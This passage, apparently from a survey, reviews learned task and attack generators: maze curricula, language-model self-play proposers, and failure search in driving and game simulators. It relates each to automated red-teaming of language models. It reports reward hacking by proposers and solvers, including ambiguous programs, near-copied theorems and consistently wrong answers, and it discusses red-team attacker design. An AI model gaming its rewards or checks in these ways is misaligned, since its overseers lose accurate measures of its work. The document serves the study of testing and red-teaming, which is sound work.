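which they call learnability. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves. It is half the probability that two attempts have different outcomes, so it expresses the same preference for intermediate difficulty as Goal GAN, without a trained generator. *DiscoGen* (2026), which uses the method as the starting code for one of its research tasks, describes two stages. The program runs the agent on a large batch of random levels to score them, then trains it on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and new random ones. The price is that estimating p takes many more attempts per level than the regret estimates need.

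For a tester, learnability has the same drawback as Goal GAN's filter, since a scenario in which a driving program always crashes scores 0. PAIRED handles that case better, because the scenario has the highest possible regret if the antagonist can avoid the crash.

### When a trained generator has won

Recent work still relies heavily on selection. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses Prioritized Level Replay, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. The best evidence for a trained generator comes from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), which adds a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes of this kind, the agent can walk around the door, so it acts as another piece of wall. The mazes that teach the agent something new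 are the small fraction that require the key.

Their generator, DEGen, builds a level while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. This allows them to divide the reward. If the regret estimate is an average of a quantity G over the agent's T steps, each generating step receives the part of that average that accrues before the next one:

r = (1/T) × (sum of G over the agent's steps until the generator acts again).

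A generator that builds the full level in advance receives a single averaged reward at the end. Some of that reward is noise because the agent may never see parts of the level.

DEGen also uses a new regret estimate, which compares the highest value the agent predicted during an attempt with the reward it then earned. Suppose the predicted value rises to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key, but the agent then fails to find the door and earns nothing. The gap of 0.8 suggests that a better policy could have succeeded from that point. Because predictions can also be too high on impossible levels, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

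| Training mazes | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 × 13, no key | DEGen about equal to the replay methods; a generator of full levels far worse |
| 13 × 13, with key and door | DEGen best; replay with the new estimate second; selection by learnability poor |
| 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, with key and door | DEGen ahead of replay and ACCEL by a wide margin |

The replay methods in the last row also used the new regret estimate, so the estimate does not explain DEGen's lead. But Mead and colleagues gave every method the same number of agent updates, and DEGen took about four times as long to run. They did not report how well replay performs with four times the computation. DEGen must also determine which part of a level the agent is about to see. This is simple in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or a robot's surroundings.

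A trained generator has therefore clearly beaten random generation plus selection when random generation rarely produced the levels that mattered and when the generator received feedback on each part of its work. Similarly, Goal GAN's advantage over uniform sampling grew as reachable goals became a smaller share of the goal space.

Useful levels cannot be too rare, however, because a generator that never produces one has no reward to learn from. Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of building mazes, in which the generator went through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each. Agents learned to solve paths averaging only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual method. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes this way. A tester can check how common useful cases are with little effort, by drawing a large sample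 from the untrained generator and counting them. If there are plenty, selecting from the sample is probably enough. If there are none, training the generator is unlikely to help until someone changes how it builds levels.

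## Language models that set problems for themselves

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves, to improve their reasoning in mathematics and programming. A proposer writes a problem and a solver attempts it, much as Alice and Bob did with OpenAI's robot arm. A language model can write an entire problem, whereas a maze generator can vary only the settings its developer left open. These experiments are evidence about how learned proposers behave, but not about red teaming, because they don't train an attacker against a defender.

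### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both set and solve problems. The only problem they supplied was a trivial program that returns its input. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description.

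Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. If the solver has to find an input that gives 12, [6] is also correct, because Python checks an answer by running the program on it. Python also computes the output when the proposer submits a problem, so the proposer cannot supply a wrong answer.

A new program has to pass three checks. It must run without errors and return something, it must avoid a list of packages that could harm the computer, and it must give the same output twice. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for a formatting error. A proposal that fails a check counts as a formatting error. For valid problems, the proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success over n attempts:

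r = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − r̄ otherwise.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average of 1 − r̄ is 1 − p. The case in which every attempt fails would have added (1 − p)ⁿ to that average but now earns nothing, so the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver's success rate p ≈ 0.26, and falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.13 at p = 0.02. The reward therefore favors harder problems than the learnability score p(1 − p), but it is still low for problems that the solver almost never solves.

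The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6.

Training the proposer contributed little to such gains. In an ablation on a related model, the average score was 46.8 when both roles were trained and 45.4 when only the solver was. The score fell further, to 43.8, without a prompt that showed the proposer earlier problems and asked for something different. In the same comparison in *CompassPlay* (2026), training the proposer raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9 but left mathematics about the same, at 47.7 compared with 48.0. In both comparisons, the two roles shared weights, so the "untrained" proposer still changed as the solver learned.

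Zhao and colleagues also tried diversity rewards, one of them modelled on the red-teaming method DiveR-CT, and saw no significant difference. In another test, they asked the proposer to build harder programs out of old ones, but it often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned its result.

### What happens without the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a system depends on its filter and how much on its rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the first, the solver predicts what a Python program will print. The second uses a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer.

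The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreement, which is the share of 16 sampled answers that match the one being scored. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, every readable proposal entered the training pool.

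| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
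| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the model learned only when the filter was on, and training collapsed completely without it. With the filter, the choice of reward changed the result by only four points. Even a solver that never saw a true answer did well on filtered problems.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. In one, which occurred when the solver's reward used true outputs, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on chance, how Python displays decimals, or side effects. The proposer's reward probably encouraged this, because a program with an unpredictable output looks like a very hard problem. This did not happen in the tiny language, where ambiguous programs are impossible.

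When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, it learned to answer consistently even when it was wrong. Suppose ten of the 16 answers share the same mistake and six are correct. Each wrong answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each correct one earns 0.375, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 answers share the mistake, each earns 1 and nothing pushes the solver away from it. In the Python runs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver was almost perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. The tiny language did not prevent this failure.

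The tiny-language scores come from 150 test problems, so each has a standard error of about 0.04. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the gains in the filtered runs may be noise.

### When true answers speed up collapse

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement among its answers, the Python solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that such a proposer writes well-defined programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to agree. The solver gets no extra reward for correct answers, so better problems only help it reach consensus faster. With the filter on, training with the same two rewards reached 0.67.

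The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the filter. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in speed. In the tiny language, the solver trained with the proposer that had true outputs ended up better, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. A safer conclusion is that giving the proposer true outputs does not make up for a solver reward that doesn't depend on correctness.

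The filter also needs to be strict. Pu and colleagues deliberately let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, using agreement and claimed outputs as the rewards. Letting through 5% widened the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. The average score across several kinds of test was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

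Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, and the paper doesn't report how much repeated runs varied, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

A strict filter kept training stable, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Letting in more invalid programs did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

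### A cheap predictor of useful tasks

Rewarding a proposer for difficulty requires a solver to attempt each problem many times. In software repair, one attempt can take tens of minutes because the solver has to search a code repository and run its tests. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replaced these attempts with a prediction. They counted a coding problem as useful if a fixed solver succeeded on one to three of eight attempts. They labelled a set of problems this way, then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to predict which problems were useful.

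During training, the generator's reward for a valid problem is the probe's score, and invalid problems receive a fixed penalty. The activations come from a frozen copy of the original generator, so the generator can raise its reward only by changing the text of the problem. The probes were not very accurate. Their balanced accuracy was between 59% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%, but they were good enough to change what the generator wrote:

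| Task and solver | Useful before training | Useful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Software repair in unseen repositories, 27-billion-parameter solver | 9.8% | 19.6% |

For software repair, a useful problem was one solved on one or two of three attempts.

Training with the real 3-billion-parameter solver in the loop raised the useful share only to 14.0% and took 53,664 solver attempts. Wolf and colleagues count 22,592 attempts for the probe, but this appears to exclude problems they labelled and then discarded to balance the training set. At the untrained generator's usual rates, finding the 1,765 useful problems in that set would have taken about 93,000 attempts. The probe more clearly saves solver attempts when several training runs share it.

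The generator also became much more repetitive. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of problems on its most common topic, sorting and ordering, rose from 32% to 74%. If useful problems were spread over topics in the same proportions as all problems, about 5.3 of every hundred problems from the trained generator were both useful and outside its main topic, compared with about 6.9 for the untrained one. Training would then have doubled the total number of useful problems but reduced the number outside the main topic.

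Using two probes and rewarding only the lower score helped a little. The main topic's share fell to 69%, but so did the useful share, to 17.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter solver, the topic's share fell from 67% to 54%, and the useful share from 12.6% to 9.8%.

### Rewarding useful changes in the solver

Two problems that the solver gets right half the time can teach very different things, and a reward based on success rates treats them alike. *CompassPlay* instead estimates whether a problem would move the solver in a useful direction. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. Let g(x) be the gradient for a verified solution to problem x, and g_ref the gradient for verified solutions to reference problems. A small training step of size η on x lowers the reference loss by approximately

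η⟨g(x), g_ref⟩,

the step size times the inner product of the gradients. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which leaves out their size. Only problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can earn it.

In coding self-play, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests. However, computing gradients slowed training. After 69 GPU-hours each, the leads were about 1.0 and 0.7 points, and after 40 GPU-hours, Absolute Zero's reward was ahead on both sets of tests.

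The second experiment used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The solver had a list of 3,323 target theorems, and the proposer wrote practice theorems based on targets the solver had already proved. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match that gradient is to copy the original theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

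The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.99 and a J of 0.95 then gets a reward of about 0.05, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.6 and a J of 0.5 gets 0.3. From iteration 60 on, fewer than 0.5% of proposals were near-copies.

After 150 iterations, the solver trained with the novelty-weighted reward had proved 2,031 of the targets (61.1%) at least once, and the solver trained with a difficulty reward had proved 2,010 (60.5%). The novelty-weighted solver reached 2,010 by iteration 93, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Over iterations 15 to 115, it led the difficulty-reward solver by an average of 13.6 theorems. Rewarding alignment without novelty gave an average lead of 3.1 over the difficulty reward, while rewarding novelty without alignment trailed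 it by 7.9. Each method had only one run, so leads this small could be chance, but the copying and its disappearance are too large to be chance.

The number of proved theorems measures coverage of a list that people supplied. The proposer wrote practice problems that helped the solver work through that list, but it did not add theorems to it.

### Drift towards familiar tasks

The same pressure that narrows an attacker's range of attacks also acts on a proposer's range of tasks, and a language model starts out much more likely to write some kinds of task than others. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that without outside correction, proposers favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones.

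They also measured how varied untrained proposers' requests were with the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of distinct kinds of request. Without examples, the two most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1 over 1,000 requests. A public collection of example instructions scored 20.0, and prompting a model with examples from the whole collection raised its score to 29.1. When each prompt was built from a single example, the requests' variety stayed closer to the collection's. Outside examples can therefore make a proposer's requests more varied before any training.

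Variety can also be superficial. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "Diversity Illusion" in self-play and counters it with a penalty based on a memory of earlier problems and a diversity measure based on skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that proposers collapse because questions in ordinary language lack the kind of verification that a game provides.

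### Difficulty without a checker

A success rate measures difficulty only if there is a way to tell which answers are correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote for arithmetic and algebra. The solver answers each question four times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agree.

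A model's answers may disagree because a question is hard, vague or has several good answers, and they may agree because the question is easy or because the model makes the same mistake every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct such a repeated mistake. The method still raised accuracy from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. These are the best scores reached during 100 training steps, so they would not show a later collapse like the one that took about 200 steps in the unfiltered Python runs.

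Training the proposer also seems to have helped only modestly in their experiments. Updating it every five steps gave 94.8% on multiplication and 60.0% on equations, compared with 93.4% and 56.3% without updates.

A language-model judge can replace the vote, but it makes errors of its own. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons designed to expose a preference for longer, better-formatted or more confident answers. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a written rubric and from 64% to 84% with one. A proposer that relies on such a judge could learn to write tasks that reward good formatting and count them as appropriately difficult.

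### What a red-teaming proposer could copy

Several of these safeguards work without a source of true answers. A red-teaming system could store every earlier goal, show the proposer a varied sample of them before it writes a new one, and reduce its reward for near-copies. The sample should include failures that people have reported, because a proposer shown only its own output has nothing to correct its biases. Progress reports should list results by kind of failure, since a combined average hid the collapse in the Python experiment.

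A filter could also check, before training starts, that each goal's success test accepts an example of the intended failure and rejects a harmless response. This would have caught the goals in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment that no longer matched their detectors. The tester should also run the judge twice on the same response and drop the goal if the verdict changes. The filter should not require the target to give the same response twice, because that would throw out failures that happen only some of the time.

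The low-compute probe would also work in red teaming, because the target often stays fixed, as the solver did. A tester would train the probe on past attacks, then use it to rank new goals before attempting them. The probe would learn the judge's errors as well as its correct verdicts, and using its score as a reward would probably narrow the range of topics again. Gradient alignment is harder to transfer because each comparison needs a verified solution, which in red teaming means an attack known to have caused the intended failure.

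Red teaming most often lacks an equivalent of Python in Absolute Zero, where running the program determines the right answer and proves that one exists. With a goal such as "make the model give dangerous advice", failed attacks don't show whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult, and another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. In the comparison with human votes described earlier, Llama Guard accepted about half of the failed attacks as successful. That error rate is higher than the 40% leak at which the Python solver collapsed, although a judging error is not the same as a leak in a task filter.

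Software agents are an exception. A program can check a test account to see whether a payment went out, a file disappeared or a password reached the wrong address. Proposed goals of this kind could therefore be filtered nearly as strictly as Python programs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that proposers, solvers and evaluators that learn together can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates. The program that checks the account should therefore stay outside the training loop.

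## Go-Explore and failure search in driving simulators and games

In a driving simulator or video game, a short program can detect most failures, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a player falling off the map. Testers can often restart the simulation from a saved point. Both make it easier to find out whether goals improve coverage, and several groups have compared guided search with random testing.

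### Remember, return, explore

Go-Explore is an exploration method for games in which rewards are very rare. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier methods struggled with such games because the agent lost track of promising places it had found, and because its own random actions kept it from returning to them.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached and groups similar states into cells. In each round, it picks a promising cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there, typically with 100 random actions. It then adds any new cells to the archive. If it reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it keeps the better route. The archive resembles that of MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming's grid, but its cells represent states reached rather than styles of behaviour.

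The simplest way to return to an earlier state is to restore a saved copy of the simulator. One version of Go-Explore that did this grouped states into cells using shrunken images of the screen, then trained a policy on the best routes it found. It averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing. When the cells instead recorded the room, the agent's position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and keys, the averages rose to 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall. The definition of a new state therefore had a large effect on the scores, although in Montezuma's Revenge the program also used this information to choose better cells to return to.

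Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore more closely with novelty rewards on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. They gave Go-Explore's cells to an agent rewarded for novelty. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration, the agent had found only a fraction of the cells and had never put the object on the right shelf.

### Returning with a goal-conditioned policy

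When a tester cannot restore the simulator to an earlier state, a goal-conditioned policy can navigate back to it. Ecoffet and colleagues trained such a policy with PPO during exploration. Because these policies often fail to reach distant goals, theirs followed the best known route to the chosen cell, one cell at a time. With the detailed cells, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. These scores are well below those of the version that restores the simulator but far above those of earlier methods.

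The policy also helped with exploration after the return. Each time exploration began, the program chose with equal probability between taking random actions and giving the policy further goals, either a cell next to the agent or a random one from the archive. Pursuing goals led to more than four times as many new cells as random actions did in both games, and its advantage grew as the policy learned. Because a simple rule chose the goals, this is evidence for training a policy to reach goals, not for training a goal proposer.

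A multi-turn attacker often would not need a policy for returning to earlier states, because a tester can restore a conversation by resending the earlier messages and replies. For an attack on a software agent, the tester would also have to restore any files or accounts that the agent had changed.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure. The attacker's actions are disturbances to the simulation, such as a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns, after each step, how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.

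The attacker receives 0 when the system fails and a very large penalty if time runs out first. At every other step, its reward is

log P(a|s),

the logarithm of the probability of disturbance a in state s. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so among sequences that end in failure, the likeliest has the highest reward. For example, ten disturbances with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001. Nine with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01 have a joint probability of about 0.004, so the attacker prefers them if both sequences cause a crash.

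This reward suits a developer who wants to know the most probable accident, but it pushes the attacker towards a single failure, as success rewards do in red teaming. The method can still find several kinds of failure during the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a new aircraft collision avoidance system, and the results contributed to the system's certification. The article also compares ACAS X with the older TCAS, using a version of the method that tests one system relative to another, much as PAIRED compares two agents.

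### When nothing measures the distance to a crash

Rewarding the attacker for likely disturbances can lead it away from failures, because a well-made system fails only under unlikely ones. Testers often add a hint, such as penalizing the attacker less when the car ends up closer to the pedestrian, but a good hint may be hard to devise. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested whether Go-Explore could find failures without one.

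Koren and Kochenderfer simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. The attacker controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. They compared Go-Explore with PPO and with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and tries promising branches more often. Each method had 100 iterations.

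| Scenario | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: distance hint, 50 steps | Likeliest crash | Crash | Least likely crash |
| Medium: no hint, 50 steps | None | Likelier crash | Less likely crash |
| Hard: no hint, 100 shorter steps | None | None | Crash |

The hard scenario differs from the medium one only in dividing time more finely, so its longer sequence of steps explains why tree search failed on it. PPO's failures are harder to interpret because the easy scenario had the distance hint but also a pedestrian who started two metres closer to the car's lane, where even average disturbances caused a crash.

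Koren and Kochenderfer then used each crash to train a new policy, starting near the end of the recorded sequence and moving to earlier and earlier points. This produced a more likely crash in every case, though it used batches ten times as large. Finding any failure first and then improving it worked better than tree search or Go-Explore alone.

The experiment did not measure coverage. The program treated the simulator as a black box, so it defined a cell by the step number and the rounded disturbance, and returned to a cell by replaying earlier disturbances. Two different traffic situations could therefore share a cell, and the program could not count different kinds of crash.

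### One goal for each safety requirement

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) uses a driving system's safety requirements as the goals. Its attacker, MORLOT, tries to make the car violate six requirements: stay in lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, arrive on time, and obey traffic lights. MORLOT can change the weather, the lighting, a pedestrian's movements, and the speed and steering of the vehicle in front.

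MORLOT keeps a separate table of action values for each of six requirements and updates all six after every action, so it learns about every requirement while pursuing one. To choose the next action, it usually uses the table for whichever unviolated requirement earned the highest reward on the previous step, so a requirement that cannot be violated does not take up a fixed share of the budget. It drops a requirement from the search after the first violation, like the simple curriculum in the ten-failure example.

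The target was TransFuser, then the highest-ranked public driving system on the leaderboard of the simulator CARLA. Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random search and with two evolutionary algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, that also pursue all six goals. Each method had ten four-hour runs on each road. The table gives the average share of the six requirements that a run violated:

| Road | Random | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
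|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 27% | 18% | 23% | 52% |
| Left turn | 28% | 13% | 15% | 48% |
| Right turn | 15% | 3% | 10% | 40% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of having several goals. Ul Haq and colleagues left out single-objective search, arguing that dividing four hours among six requirements would leave too little time for each. MORLOT was also the only method that could react to traffic during a simulation, while the evolutionary algorithms had to choose sequences of up to 2,500 changes in advance.

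The size of MORLOT's lead is also in doubt. MORLOT made the car hit another vehicle in 22 of 30 runs, while no other method did so in any run. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison after removing a confounding factor in how the original study measured collisions, and MORLOT's form of reinforcement learning did no better than random testing. Without the vehicle collisions, MORLOT still has 22 violations to random search's 9 on the right turn in the original results, but only 21 to 16 on the straight road and 19 to 17 on the left turn.

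Some of the goals also had unhelpful rewards. For late arrival, the published formula gives a higher reward as the car gets closer to its destination, the opposite of what a tester wants. Random search made the car late in 17 of 30 runs, and MORLOT did so in 12. For traffic lights, the reward is 0 until a violation occurs, while the distance-based rewards are always at least 1. MORLOT would therefore never have used the traffic-light table while any distance-based goal remained. One always remained, because no run made the car hit a fixed object. MORLOT's eight traffic-light violations must have come from random actions or from actions chosen for other goals.

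Giamattei and colleagues also suspected that some reward components gave contradictory or useless feedback. They addressed this and replaced the tables, which require rounding positions and speeds, with a method that handles continuous values. Their new attacker did beat random testing. One goal per requirement was not enough without rewards that led towards each violation.

### Covering a game map

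Game testers need to know which places a player can reach, including places that should be out of bounds. In *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) used Go-Explore for this at Microsoft. They took their list of goals from the navigation mesh, the game data that defines where computer-controlled characters can walk. Every 128 steps, the program moved an agent to a previously reached position, and the agent took random actions from there.

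They compared two rules for choosing that position. One favoured positions close to a goal that no agent had reached, and the other favoured positions with few visits. On a map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres, the goal rule covered the navigation mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions. Many of the positions it missed would interest a tester most, because a reachable place far from the mesh often indicates a bug, such as a climbable wall that lets players fall off the map. Goals taken from the mesh could not include such places, so they drew the search towards what the designers already expected. Lu and colleagues recommend combining the two rules.

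With the same choice of starting positions, a learned novelty reward did better than random actions early in training but worse by the end. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) found that a novelty reward did better than random actions on a smaller map that required climbing and sequences of jumps. Their agents, rewarded for visiting rarely seen positions, covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours, while random agents with the same restart rule reached only the easy areas. Part of the reason for the different result may be that Gordillo and colleagues restarted agents every 3,000 steps instead of every 128. With frequent restarts, a random agent doesn't have to repeat a long route.

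The most direct test of choosing goals comes from the game company Tencent. Celemin (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing*, paired a goal proposer with a policy already trained to walk to any target on the map. For every location, the proposer calculates

a = f − u,

where f is a smoothed count of visits and u is higher in areas far from any visited place. It then sends the agent to the location with the lowest value. The agent also takes random actions on the way, more often in unfamiliar areas. Celemin tested each version in 20 one-hour runs and measured its coverage relative to random targets with no random actions:

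| Targets | No random actions | Constant rate of random actions | More random actions in unfamiliar areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Chosen by the proposer | 2.43 | 1.81 | 2.52 |

Choosing the targets more than doubled coverage when the agent took no random actions, but added only 19% when it took well-placed ones. Target selection and random actions provide much of the same benefit, as in the ant experiments, where simple exploration methods provided most of the benefit of hierarchy. The proposer is a formula over a map of past visits and needs no training.

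### Random tests that fill the gaps

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes Prior Random Testing, a form of random testing that puts each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones instead of drawing it independently. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and a tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while the middle of the largest interior gap is only 0.2 from one. The test after that goes near 0.5. With several settings, the program fills the widest gap in one, keeps only the earlier tests close to that value, and repeats the process for the next setting.

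The method tries extreme values first, and a tester can redirect it to wherever the task seems hardest. Lin and colleagues compared it with five other methods on trained agents that failed fewer than 250 of 100,000 random tests. Results for two of the four tasks appear below. Entropy here measures how widely 10,000 tests spread over the possible starting conditions. It can be negative, and its values can only be compared within a task.

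| Method | Cart Pole: tests to first failure | Cart Pole: entropy | Mountain Car: tests to first failure | Mountain Car: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 0.45 | 444 | 0.09 |
| Plain random | 492 | 0.21 | 2,177 | 0.02 |
| MDPFuzz, guided by reward | 2,341 | −0.31 | 96 | −0.57 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | −4.35 | 656 | −1.20 |
| Trained diffusion model | 658 | −22.04 | over 96,000 | −9.52 |

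In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards don't help a search find failures. Plain random testing beat every other method there except Prior Random Testing. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after 96 tests. That figure excludes 2,000 preparatory tests, which would bring its total close to that of plain random testing.

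The diffusion model's poor result is weak evidence against trained generators in general. Its training failed to converge, and it proposed impossible starting conditions, which Lin and colleagues moved to the nearest allowed values. Prior Random Testing also benefited from Lin and colleagues' knowledge of which starting conditions are hard. It has higher entropy than plain random testing because it aims for even spacing.

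The entropy describes the tests, not the failures they cause. MAP-Elites found many failures in Cart Pole, but they were concentrated in a few areas and missed one region. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, came closer to counting distinct failures by recording how the agent moved in each failed test, grouping similar movements, and counting the groups.

Their method, INDAGO-Nexus, is an evolutionary search with two objectives. One is the probability of failure, which a small network predicts from the agent's training records, and the other is the difference between a new scenario and those already selected. The older INDAGO seeks only probable failures. Over 50 runs, the median results were:

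| Agent under test | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 |
| Self-driving car | 3 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid walker | 1 | 1 |

In the parking task, the total number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10 while the number of distinct failures rose, so the search traded success rate for coverage, as in the ten-failure example. The search rewarded differences between scenarios, but the count used differences in the agent's behaviour, so the gain is more than the attacker improving its own reward. The gain depended on how the program chose from the search results. When it always took the scenario most likely to cause a failure, the parking count dropped to 3 or 4.

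Neither study trained a policy to reach goals. Their results are a baseline that a trained attacker should match, much as random generation plus selection was for PAIRED's mazes.

### Why coverage is easier to measure in a simulator

Positions in a game have coordinates, so a program can count the places an agent has visited and estimate how many exist. Gordillo and colleagues estimated that their map had about 25,000 points, so they could report 90% coverage. Nobody can make a similar estimate for conversations, and distances between texts depend on the embedding model that computes them.

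Fixed rules can also replace a language-model judge. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a game tester called Wuji that detects bugs with four rules derived from 1,349 real bugs. It found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. Rules also need care, even for simple events like collisions, as the replication of MORLOT showed.

In simulators, testers can also remove failures that no agent could have avoided. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) runs each test on several trained agents and scores it by the share that fail, so a test that four of five agents fail scores 0.8. A test that all of them fail scores 0 and is discarded, because it may be impossible to pass. Red teamers need this check less, since a language model can usually refuse a harmful request.

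Even so, an agent can visit every place on a map and still miss a bug that appears only when it walks into a wall. Celemin added a "ghost wall" to one level, a wall that looks solid but lets players through. Agents that took random actions in unfamiliar areas passed through it many more times than agents that walked straight to their targets, although they covered only slightly more of the map.

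## Attacks that succeed at the wrong goal

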